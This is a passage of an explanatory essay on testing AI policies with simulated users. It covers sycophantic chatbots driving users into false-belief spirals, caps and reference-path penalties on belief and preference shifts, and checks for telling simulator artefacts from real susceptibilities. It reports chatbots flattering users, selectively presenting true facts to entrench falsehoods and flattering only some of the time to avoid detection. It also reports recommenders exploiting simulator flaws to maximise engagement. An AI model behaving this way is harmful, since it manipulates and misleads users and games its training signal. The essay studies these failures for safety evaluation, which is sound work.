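A false belief can also sustain itself when the chatbot is honest much of the time. If a user is almost certain that vaccines are dangerous, the next reply supports this with probability

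$$\pi + 0.4(1-\pi),$$

which exceeds one half when $\pi$ is above 1/6. At $\pi = 0.5$, it is 70%. As a rough estimate for leading chatbots, Chandra and colleagues take 50% to 70% from tests by Fanous and colleagues. Those tests used medical and mathematical questions, so they are only a loose guide to what happens in a long personal conversation.

Under the same formula, if a fully sycophantic chatbot is one of several sources the user trusts equally, honest messages have to outnumber the chatbot's by more than five to one before they tend to pull a nearly certain user back. Fewer messages would be enough if the evidence were stronger. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) presents a later mathematical model that also has two stable belief states, one of them delusional, and the user's opinion may switch between them. The states arise from the user's biases and liking for flattery, together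 with outside factors such as the chatbot's sycophancy and how genuine the sources are.

The naive user's only mistake is a wrong assumption about the source, as in the earlier example of a chatbot that always calls a claim true. The working paper *Misspecified Bayesianism* proves that someone who updates rationally from a wrong model of their evidence can end up with essentially any belief, if there are finitely many possibilities and they initially gave each one a nonzero probability.

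Chandra and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that invents claims at random instead of agreeing with the user. It caused some delusional spirals, but significantly fewer than the sycophantic chatbot at every value of $\pi$ above zero, so false claims alone do not explain the results.

### Facts and warnings

Chandra and colleagues tested whether it would help to stop the chatbot from lying. Their factual chatbot can report only true evidence but, when sycophantic, picks the piece that best supports the user's opinion. With naive users, it caused fewer spirals than the chatbot that could invent claims, but the spiral rate still rose with $\pi$ and was significantly above the honest chatbot's rate even at $\pi = 0.1$.

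The chatbot can sustain a false belief just by selecting which facts to present, because it has two pieces of evidence to choose from. The chance that at least one supports the false claim is $1 - 0.6^2$, or 64%, compared with 40% for a piece picked at random. Chandra and colleagues used two pieces for convenience. With ten, the chance would be 99.4%, and the factual chatbot could support a false belief almost as reliably as one that lies. A real chatbot can usually find more than two facts on a subject, so the simulation may understate how much harm a chatbot can do by presenting facts selectively.

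They also tested an informed user, who knows the chatbot may be sycophantic but doesn't know how often. This user starts by treating every value of $\pi$ as equally likely and learns about the chatbot and the vaccines at the same time. At every level of sycophancy, spirals were much rarer than with naive users. They were still significantly more common than with an honest chatbot when $\pi$ was between 0.1 and 0.5, and became less common from about 0.6 upwards.

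The decline occurs because the informed user can easily recognise a chatbot that agrees with almost everything, learns to discount its replies, and stays near 50%. A chatbot that replies honestly about half the time gives enough useful information to earn some trust, and that trust makes its sycophantic replies more persuasive. Rewarding a policy for making such users certain could therefore teach it to flatter them only some of the time.

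Combining the two measures did not remove the problem either. Spirals with the factual chatbot remained rarer among informed users than naive ones, but the rate among informed users rose with $\pi$ and was significantly above the honest chatbot's once $\pi$ reached 0.2. The factual chatbot also caused more spirals among informed users than the one that could lie. Chandra and colleagues suggest that selective facts leave fewer statistical signs of sycophancy than invented ones.

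They show most of these rates only in graphs, and with 10,000 conversations per setting, even a small difference can be statistically significant. They acknowledge that some of the remaining increases are small, but argue that small rates matter at scale. They quote OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, who pointed out that 0.1% of a billion users is a million people.

### Do people follow such paths?

The simulation proves that a rational update rule does not prevent large shifts toward false beliefs, but it cannot measure how often these happen to real people. Its users get all their evidence from the chatbot, never get bored and have no friends to contradict them. Chandra and colleagues describe their ideal user as an upper limit on how well people can resist a sycophantic chatbot. I think this claim is too strong, because a stubborn person who ignored the chatbot would never spiral into false belief.

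Some people do develop such beliefs. Chandra and colleagues cite almost 300 cases documented by the Human Line Project, but this count doesn't give a rate because it leaves out everyone who used a chatbot without harm. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that 37.5% of chatbot messages in participants' real conversations attributed grand significance to the user. This is evidence that real chatbots flatter in the way the model assumes, but the figure doesn't measure how much each message changed anyone's mind.

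*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) comes closer to measuring the steps. In its experiment, 557 people were asked to discover the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but people often guess something narrower, such as "increases by 2". In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess and their confidence in it, from 0 to 100. Between rounds, a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-5.1 gave them another sequence that fitted the rule.

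| How the chatbot chose sequences | Change in confidence, first to last round | Found the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Told to confirm the guess | +9.5 | 8.4% |
| No special instructions | +5.4 | 5.9% |
| Random even numbers | −56.8 | 29.5% |

Without special instructions, the chatbot had much the same effect as one told to confirm the guess. Participants became more confident and seldom found the rule. Confidence rose by 5.4 points over two updates, or less than 3 points each, so a 5-point cap would have allowed the average rise. With random sequences, confidence fell by 56.8 points, but the same cap would have limited the fall to 10. A step cap can therefore let false confidence build up slowly while blocking the sudden doubt that a good counterexample should cause.

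The task took a median of 5.4 minutes, and participants had little at stake in a number puzzle. The experiment is evidence that beliefs can move in small steps in the wrong direction, but not that they keep moving over 12 or 50 messages on a subject people care about. Batista and Griffiths acknowledge that firmly held political or social beliefs may be harder to move, or may be even more vulnerable if chatbots are trained to avoid giving offence.

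### A cap on the total

A developer can limit the total change directly with a cumulative cap, $D$, on the distance from the user's starting belief $b_0$:

$$|b_t - b_0| \le D \quad \text{at every turn } t.$$

If $D$ is 20 points, the user in the 12-message example reaches 70% after three messages and stays there, however long the chatbot continues.

A policy rewarded for changing beliefs will try to bring every user to the 70% cap, and it can do so in the first three messages. Whether the cap is an improvement depends on how sure people need to be before they act. If simulated customers buy a supplement once they are 65% sure that it works, the cap prevents no sales, but if they need to be 75% sure, it prevents all of them.

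A cumulative cap can also make a test result look better than it is. In the vaccine simulation, a cap of 45 points would reduce the rate of catastrophic spirals to zero, because no user could get past 95%. Many users would still be 95% sure of something false, and some might cancel an appointment. A developer who adds such a cap should report both how many users reach it and how many pass the threshold for harm.

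A user who begins at 80% can become completely certain without moving more than 20 points. And if the simulator takes a new starting belief each session, a user can go from 50% to 70% on Monday, 90% on Tuesday and 100% on Wednesday. To limit the cumulative shift, the developer has to keep the original starting belief for as long as the policy interacts with the user.

The most serious problem is that people sometimes should change their minds completely. In the vaccine simulation, an honest chatbot's replies support the truth three times out of five. That is an average net gain of one supporting reply every five rounds, so a user takes about 60 rounds to become 99% sure that vaccines are safe. A 20-point cap would stop this user at 70%, the same level at which it would stop a user misled by a sycophantic chatbot. Training with the cap would not reward a policy for continuing to teach either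 user.

If a developer knows the answer to a factual question, such as one about vaccine safety or the rule behind a number sequence, they can cap movement away from that answer and leave movement toward it uncapped. This wouldn't work for a question such as whether to raise taxes, which has no agreed answer.

### Decay towards a baseline

Instead of stopping the belief at a fixed distance, a developer can make it drift back towards a baseline. The forgetful Bayesian user described earlier does this, with 50% as the baseline. To use the starting belief instead, let $\ell_t$ be the difference between the current and starting log-odds, of which a fraction $\kappa$ fades before each new message. If every message multiplies the odds by 1.5, then

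$$\ell_{t+1} = (1-\kappa)\,\ell_t + \ln 1.5,$$

and the difference approaches a limit of $\ln(1.5)/\kappa$. For a user who starts at 50%, the belief levels off at 98.3% when $\kappa$ is 0.1 and at 88.4% when it is 0.2. There is no sudden edge, and the user can still respond to each message. But the limit depends on the strength of the messages, so a policy that finds more persuasive ones can push the belief higher.

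Real opinions probably fade too slowly for decay to provide much protection during regular use. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), roughly 40% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. If the user's log-odds fade at that rate and the chatbot sends one supporting message a day, the user's belief passes 99% on the 14th day, compared with the 12th if nothing fades. A much larger $\kappa$ would keep the belief lower, but the simulated user would then forget far faster than people do.

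Decay has more effect once contact ends. If the messages stopped on the 14th day, the user's belief would fall to about 86% a month later. By including decay and running the simulation past the last message, a developer can therefore distinguish a policy that changes someone's mind for an afternoon from one that has to keep repeating its messages.

### Distance from a reference path

With a fixed baseline, every lasting change counts as a departure from normal, even though people's views also change on their own. A developer can instead compare the user with a reference path, which is how their beliefs or preferences would have developed without the policy's influence, and penalise the policy for the difference.

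In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) developed an early version of this method for preferences. Like Curmei and colleagues, they use lists of numbers to represent the user's preferences at time $t$, $u_t$, and the item the user chooses, $x_t$. Engagement, $x_t \cdot u_t$, is the sum of the products of the matching numbers.

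A recommender's logs contain the items it offered and the ones people chose, but not their preferences. Carroll and colleagues therefore use a neural network to estimate a user's next preferences from this history. A fixed choice rule turns those estimates into a probability of choosing each item in the next set, and they train the network to make these probabilities fit the recorded choices. To test a new recommender, they give the items it offers to the model, draw a simulated choice from the resulting probabilities, add that choice to the history and repeat.

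The developer has to supply the choice rule, and different preferences can sometimes produce the same choices, so a model that predicts clicks well may still have inferred the wrong preferences. Carroll and colleagues got reasonable estimates with a moderately wrong choice rule, but larger errors in the rule gave worse results.

They call changes they are willing to trust "safe shifts", and they expect the recommender to do little harm within a "trust region" around these shifts. One version uses the user's initial preferences as the reference, so any change counts as a departure. The other uses "natural" shifts, which they approximate by simulating the same user with a recommender that picks items at random.

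The distance from a safe path is

$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t \cdot u_t - x_t \cdot u_t^{safe}\right],$$

where $u_t^{safe}$ is what the user's preferences would have been on that path. It measures how much more the chosen items appeal to the user as they are now than to the person they would otherwise have become. The trust region has no hard border. With the weights that Carroll and colleagues chose, the recommender simply maximises the sum of engagement under current, initial and natural preferences.

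They tested the method on simulated users whose true preferences they knew. Each preference was a direction on a circle, and most users started near 130 degrees. Users chose more predictably near 80 and 270 degrees, especially 270, which let a recommender get more engagement there. With random recommendations, users tended to drift towards 80 degrees, but a recommender trained for long-term engagement drove them to 270. The table gives the total engagement from the chosen items, measured under each set of preferences.

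| Preferences used to judge the items | Trained for immediate engagement | Trained for long-term engagement | Long-term, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Natural | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the long-term recommender gave users items that suited their new preferences but that they would not have liked otherwise. The penalty largely corrected this, and the sum of the three scores rose from 6.33 to 16.05. A rise was to be expected, because only the penalised recommender was trained to maximise this sum. The penalty also reduced current engagement by 30%, which Carroll and colleagues describe as slight.

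The measure can be negative, so it is not a true distance. The penalised recommender's items suited users' initial preferences better than their current ones, by 6.21 to 5.28. The formula therefore gave it a small bonus instead of a penalty for departing from the initial preferences. To know how far preferences have moved, a developer should also measure the change in $u_t$ itself.

In practice, a developer wouldn't know people's true preferences and would have to train and test the recommender on the learned user model. When Carroll and colleagues trained recommenders this way, the penalised one still scored far better than the unpenalised one with the true simulated users, at 15.52 to 3.36. Testing on the learned model gave an accurate estimate of the penalised score, at 15.15, but an estimate of 7.17 for the unpenalised score, more than twice its true value.

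As part of that error, the learned model missed the warning sign the method was meant to detect. The unpenalised recommender's items scored −1.83 when judged by natural preferences, but the learned model estimated 1.48. A developer who relied on that estimate and rejected only recommenders with negative scores would have approved this one. The learned model did rank the two recommenders correctly, so in this test it was more reliable for comparing policies than for deciding whether one was safe.

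### When the reference path is a poor guide

Carroll and colleagues recognised in 2022 that any list of safe shifts would probably be incomplete, so their penalty would also count against some harmless or useful changes. For example, if good recommendations lead someone to discover and love jazz, their tastes have developed differently from how they would have under random recommendations. The penalty applies just as it would if the recommender had drawn that person into a conspiracy theory.

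In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) compare eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences a system should satisfy. They place the 2022 method among those that judge outcomes by natural preferences, and identify two weaknesses in it. It forgoes helping people improve more than they would have anyway, and it can still reward harmful influence.

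One of their examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, illustrates the second weakness. A man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, but he does nothing about it. An assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would hate it. If the assistant did nothing, Derek would keep his ambition, so his natural preferences favour the life of a poet. An assistant that satisfies those preferences will push him into that life and keep him there, however unhappy he becomes.

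They also considered a hard bound that requires a person's preferences to develop exactly as they would if the system did nothing. This rules out such influence by definition, but in most of their examples it left doing nothing as the only optimal policy. Another rule allows influence only if every version of the person that the system could bring about would consider the result at least as good as inaction. This rule can also leave inaction as the only option, because after a change a person may disagree completely with their earlier self.

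These examples are small and deliberately constructed, so they show that each rule can fail but not how often. Carroll and colleagues conclude that developers must either be very cautious or decide for themselves which kinds of influence are acceptable.

For factual beliefs, a developer can choose a better reference path than inaction. In the vaccine simulation, the reference could be what the same user would believe after talking with an honest chatbot that picks its evidence at random. This reference moves towards the truth as evidence accumulates, so a policy that teaches the user honestly receives little or no penalty, while one that makes the user 99% sure of a falsehood receives a large one. This comparison is easy in the simulation because its designers decided what evidence exists and how often it is right. On a disputed question, the developer would first have to decide what counts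 as an impartial selection of the evidence.

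## Telling an artefact from a real susceptibility at the bound

Suppose a video app trains its policy with a two-hour session cap, and most simulated viewers watch for the full two hours. The policy's main tactic is to show the opening parts of serials and never the endings. People do stay up for a cliffhanger, so the policy may have found a real susceptibility. But the tactic may also work only because the simulated viewers never notice that the endings are missing, which would make it a simulator artefact. A developer could use the checks below on any policy that sits at a bound.

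### Counting the runs at the limit

Tax economists study a similar pattern. Where the tax rate rises above a certain income, people who respond to the higher rate tend to report incomes right at the threshold. In 2010 Emmanuel Saez measured this bunching in US tax returns by comparing the number of taxpayers near each threshold with the number expected from incomes further away. He found clear bunching at one threshold of a tax credit for low earners, but it came mainly from the self-employed, who have more control over the income they report. The bunching therefore showed that people had responded to the threshold, but not that they had changed how much they worked.

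A developer can count simulated sessions in the same way. A hard cap produces some bunching under any policy, because every session that would have run longer ends exactly at the cap. The developer needs a comparison, such as the old recommender with the same simulated viewers and cap. If $s$ is the share of sessions that end at the cap under the new policy and $s_0$ the share under the old one, the excess is $s - s_0$. In the video app, $s$ is 71% and $s_0$ is 3%, so the excess is 68 percentage points. With a soft bound, sessions may end slightly past the limit, so the developer has to count every session that ends close to it.

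Knowing which viewers account for the excess helps identify its cause, which can't be determined from its size alone. If simulated commuters on a 20-minute train journey reach two hours as often as simulated night-time viewers, the excess is probably an artefact of the simulator. A real susceptibility is more likely if the excess comes mainly from the kinds of viewer who already watch longest in the logs. An excess near zero doesn't rule out a real susceptibility, since a policy that manipulates viewers in their first ten minutes may never bring them near the cap.

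### Retraining under other limits

The developer can then retrain the policy under a tighter and a looser cap. Each cap needs several training runs, because two runs with the same settings can produce different strategies. The table gives invented averages for the video app, where the policy earns one point per minute.

| Session cap (minutes) | Score (average minutes watched) | Sessions that end at the cap | Unfinished serials as a share of videos shown |
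|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 41 | 22% | 4% |
| 120 | 95 | 71% | 63% |
| 240 | 179 | 70% | 66% |

Loosening the cap raises the score by about 0.9 points per extra minute between the first two caps and 0.7 between the last two, so the cap is binding. Either an artefact or a real susceptibility would produce this rise, so the policy's strategy is more informative than its score. The policy hardly uses unfinished serials under the 60-minute cap but relies on them under the other two. They seem to need more than an hour to work, which gives the developer a specific tactic to investigate.

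The last two rows also suggest that the simulated viewers don't get tired. Under the middle cap, 71% of them reach two hours, and under the loosest cap, 70% reach four. The two policies show a similar mix of videos, so hardly anyone who reaches two hours seems to leave in the next two. Suppose that in the app's logs only one in ten sessions that reach two hours also reaches four. Those logs come from the old recommender, and serials might raise the figure, but probably not to the simulation's 99%. The four-hour sessions are therefore likely to be an artefact.

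If only 10% of the simulated sessions had reached four hours, the viewers would have tired at a rate much closer to the one in the logs. A real weakness for serials would then more plausibly explain the two-hour sessions. If the score and the strategy had been the same under all three caps, the sweep could not have been used to tell an artefact from a real susceptibility, because none of the caps would have been restraining the policy.

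### Giving each user a different limit

A developer can also vary the cap within one training run by randomly assigning each simulated viewer a limit of 60, 120 or 240 minutes, so the policy can't rely on everyone stopping at the same moment. Economists use a related check when a government moves a tax threshold. If the threshold caused reported incomes to bunch around it, the bunch should move with it.

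Suppose the policy learned under the fixed cap to place its best cliffhanger at minute 115, but stops doing so once the caps vary. That behaviour was an artefact, because it was a response to a number in the program. The unfinished serials may still be effective on viewers with every cap. A real susceptibility would produce that result, but so would an error that all the simulated viewers share, such as failing to notice the missing endings.

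The caps must not depend on the viewers' other characteristics. If every simulated student has a 240-minute cap, the policy can identify students from their clicks and time its tactics as before, so the check cannot distinguish an artefact from a real susceptibility.

### Replacing the user model

To find errors that all the simulated viewers share, the developer can keep the trained policy and the cap but change the user model. In the LOGIGEN experiments, an agent that had learned to exploit one predictable simulated customer did worse in this kind of test. If the new viewers leave after half an hour of unfinished serials, the tactic was probably an artefact of the first model, unless the error is in the second model.

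If the tactic still works on the second model, the strength of the evidence for a real susceptibility depends on where that model came from. Two language models that learned from much the same text may share a weakness that people don't have, so their agreement is weak evidence. Agreement with a model fitted to records of real viewers is stronger evidence.

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) ran a large substitution test of this kind in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of a small language model as assistants, each with a different simulated user. The simplest simulated user was a language model instructed to play one. Another was the same model fine-tuned on messages that people had written to chatbots, from a public collection called WildChat. Two other language models judged how helpful the assistant was in each conversation.

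They then paired each assistant with simulated users it had not trained with. They had fine-tuned one of these users on a separate set of conversations and had not used it to train any assistant. The table gives some of the judges' average scores, out of 100.

| Simulated user in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained with role-playing user | Trained with fine-tuned user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
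| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Fine-tuned on separate conversations | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

Training with the role-playing user raised the assistant's score by 20 points with that user, but by only 12 with either of the fine-tuned users. The other assistant gained almost 22 points with the fine-tuned users, so the fact that they were harder to please doesn't explain the first assistant's smaller gain. About 40% of the first assistant's improvement therefore seems to have depended on the user it trained with.

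The remaining 12 points are harder to interpret because Suh and colleagues changed the simulated user but kept the same judges. An assistant that had learned to write in a way the judges score highly would keep that advantage with any user.

### Testing on people

Suh and colleagues also tested the assistants with 283 people, who had to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement. For at least five turns, each person saw replies from two anonymous assistants side by side, chose the better one and continued the conversation from it.

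| Comparison | Share of choices for the first assistant | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with fine-tuned user, against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with fine-tuned user, against trained with role-playing user | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |
| Trained with role-playing user, against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |

The assistant trained with the role-playing user did no better than chance against the untrained one. The 12 points it had kept in the substitution test brought no detectable benefit with people. The interval does not rule out a small benefit, and the trial covered only writing tasks. The substitution test alone would have led a developer to expect a clear improvement.

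The trial measured preference, and people may also prefer an assistant that flatters them, so it can show that an improvement is real but not that it is good for the user. Some participants' comments are reassuring, since they described the winning assistant as more personal, natural and aware of the context.

The trial also provides little evidence about the bound itself, because Suh and colleagues varied the simulated user but not the limit on conversation length. They ended training conversations after five user messages, a limit that covers 91% of WildChat conversations. Repeating the training with different limits would show whether the assistants learn something different from longer conversations.

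For the video app, a harmless test of serials could be a 30-minute afternoon session, since it would be wrong to keep people up until four in the morning. Participants watch travel serials and may leave at any time for the same pay. Half see complete stories and half see only the openings, and everyone can watch the endings afterwards. For beliefs, the number puzzle that Batista and Griffiths used is suitable because a wrong idea about the sequence 2-4-6 hurts nobody.

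The developer then puts simulated viewers through the same 30 minutes. Suppose unfinished serials raise the share who stay to the end from 40% to 95% in the simulation, but only from 40% to 42% among people. The simulated response would then be mostly an artefact. A rise to 70% among people would show that the tactic works on them too, though less strongly.

A trial that finds no difference is inconclusive if it had too few participants to detect one, or if the tactic takes an hour to work and the trial was shorter. It may also miss a small susceptible group. By the rule of three, if a trial finds no cases among 300 participants, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence.

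### How simulated users react to an unfamiliar system

A policy at a bound often behaves very differently from the system whose logs trained the simulator. Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026), in *ConvApparel*, tested how well simulated users cope with such a change. They collected 4,146 conversations in which 897 people shopped for clothes with a chatbot. A helpful recommender handled about 80% of the shopping tasks, and a deliberately bad one, which misread keywords, dwelt on trivia and searched poorly, handled the rest. Shoppers rated the helpful recommender higher on satisfaction (0.38 versus 0.23) and lower on frustration (0.06 versus 0.16).

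Meshi and colleagues built three simulated shoppers from Google's Gemini models. The first had only written instructions, and the second also had similar real conversations as examples. They fine-tuned the third on the real conversations. In the main test, the second and third learned only from conversations with the good recommender and then interacted with the bad one. Like real shoppers, they showed more frustration, asked for clarification more often and accepted fewer recommendations.

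Meshi and Goldman (2026) report in *ConvApparel*, a shorter account of the same work, that the simulator with only instructions stayed unnaturally polite and patient. With such a user, a policy could reach a session cap without giving the user any reason to stay.

These results depend on a language model's judgement of how frustrated the simulated shoppers were. Meshi and colleagues found a correlation of only about 0.17 between such judgements and real shoppers' own reports. People who read the transcripts did no better, so frustration is hard to infer from text.

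All three simulators did badly on another test, in which Meshi and colleagues trained a classifier to tell human conversations from simulated ones. The classifier gave the simulated conversations an average probability of 0.4% of being human. A simulator can therefore react in the right direction and still be easy to recognise. When the only simulator in the training data was the one with instructions, the classifier recognised just 4% of the fine-tuned simulator's conversations as simulated. A classifier used to filter out implausible runs may likewise miss any artefact that was absent from its training data.

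Meshi and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only one kind of bad recommender. A policy at a bound is more likely to be unusually persuasive than unusually bad, and a simulated viewer who gets annoyed by poor service may still have no resistance to a cliffhanger. They also ran the test in the other direction, giving a simulator examples from the bad recommender and then pairing it with the good one, and the results were consistent. This reversed test is closer to the case of an improved policy, but it used a helpful recommender rather than a manipulative one.

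*Controllable User Simulation* extends the test to more systems. Its simulators were trained on shoppers' conversations with nine assistants, then tested with four others that had different styles. With a very terse assistant, people wrote 11.7 words per message and a standard simulator wrote 25.4. A simulator that updated its estimate of the user's mood at every turn and had access to the assistant's instructions wrote 11.8.

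### Why matching the average length is not enough

*Controllable User Simulation* also shows that a realistic conversation length is weak evidence that a simulated user behaves like a person. In the WildChat data, people's conversations averaged 4.31 turns. When a language model played the user from a summary of a real conversation, the average was 8.62. Telling the model to keep to about four turns lowered the average to 4.45, but the simulated users still wrote highly detailed requests 38.2% of the time, compared with 11.5% for people, and refined their requests step by step 19.5% of the time, compared with 48.4%.

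An average is also insensitive to what happens near a limit, because few sessions get that far. Suppose real sessions average 40 minutes, and the 1% that reach 110 minutes last another 5 on average. In the simulator, the same share reach 110 minutes but last another 60. This error raises the simulated average by 0.55 minutes, which a developer would hardly notice. But if a policy brings most viewers to 110 minutes, the simulator will overestimate most sessions by about 55 minutes.

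The developer should therefore compare real and simulated viewers close to the limit. One way is to have the simulator continue recorded sessions from the 110-minute mark and check whether simulated viewers leave as soon as the real ones did. Suh and colleagues suggest a similar method for training, in which each simulation starts partway through a real conversation and runs for only a few turns, so that errors stay small. They note that a policy trained this way may not learn tactics whose benefits come later, such as asking a clarifying question, but this does not matter when the method is used only for testing.

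Convincing replies aren't enough evidence either. In a test for *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, 360 people tried to pick the real user's reply from a pair, and in chat conversations they chose the simulator's reply 57% of the time. But they judged single replies, which don't show when a simulated user would leave the conversation.

### Unrealistic users as probes

The checks so far treat unrealistic behaviour in a simulated user as a fault, but Yao, Halpern and colleagues (2020) built unrealistic users deliberately in *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users*. They argue that a realistic model of users is at least as hard to build as a good recommender, and that simple test users can show a recommender's own effects. One user always takes the top recommendation, and another picks at random. Neither has any preferences, so any trend in what they consume must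 come from the recommender.

These users took recommendations from a large commercial recommender with millions of items. Each user started with one random item, which on average was at the 50th percentile of popularity. For users who picked recommendations at random, the first one they took was on average 34 percentile points more popular than the starting item, and after 50 choices they were at the 83rd percentile.

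After the first jump, popularity drifted slightly downwards on average, but it rose for 41% of the random pickers. For the top 5%, it rose by more than 0.44 points per choice, or about 22 points over 50 choices. A plausibility bound would make the random pickers less useful, because it would add human behaviour that the test is meant to exclude. The results show what the recommender can do to a user, but not how many people will experience it.

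### Rare users

Yao and colleagues also want to test for harms that are unlikely but possible. They give the example of a food recommender with a few users prone to skipping meals for dessert. Even if such users are rare, it is worth knowing whether the recommender would encourage the habit.

A tight bound can remove people with a real susceptibility from the simulation. Suppose one person in a thousand can't stop in the middle of a story and will watch serials until morning. With a two-hour session cap, no simulated viewer ever watches all night, so the problem doesn't show up in the test. A platform with 10 million users would have 10,000 such viewers. Under the cap, the policy gets no reward for keeping them past two hours, but nothing trains it to stop.

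A developer can train the policy with the cap and then test it without it. At the true rate of one vulnerable viewer in a thousand, a test on 1,000 simulated viewers would include about one, so the developer might make 500 of the 1,000 vulnerable instead.

*Controllable User Simulation* recommends describing simulated users by traits they have before the interaction starts, rather than by how it ends. In one example, a recommender can offer an item that 80% of people buy or one that 20% buy. The old recommender offered each half the time, so half of its customers bought something. A simulator that uses the final outcome as its label still produces a 50% purchase rate when a new recommender always offers the better item. Similarly, a simulated viewer labelled "watches all night" might do so however dull the videos are, whereas one who "finds it hard to stop mid-story" will stay only if the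 policy exploits that trait.

### Training, stress testing and forecasting

For training, a developer needs bounds that keep the policy from being rewarded for responses no real person would give. It helps to vary the caps between users and to use several user models from different sources, because a tactic then has to work in more than one simulation. It is still unknown how realistic the simulated users have to be. Meshi and Goldman propose to find out by training recommenders with better simulators and measuring how well those recommenders do with people.

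A stress test is meant to show whether harm is possible, so it should include vulnerable users and simple probes, with few limits other than physical ones such as reading speed. A harmful result is a reason to investigate, first with another user model and then with people, using a harmless version of the test.

A forecast needs the most realism. The developer has to fit the simulated users to behavioural data, include rare kinds of people at their true frequency and check the predictions against a trial. Yao's random pickers don't belong in a forecast, and the 500 vulnerable viewers from the stress test need a much smaller weight. Otherwise the forecast could predict that half the app's audience will watch serials until morning.
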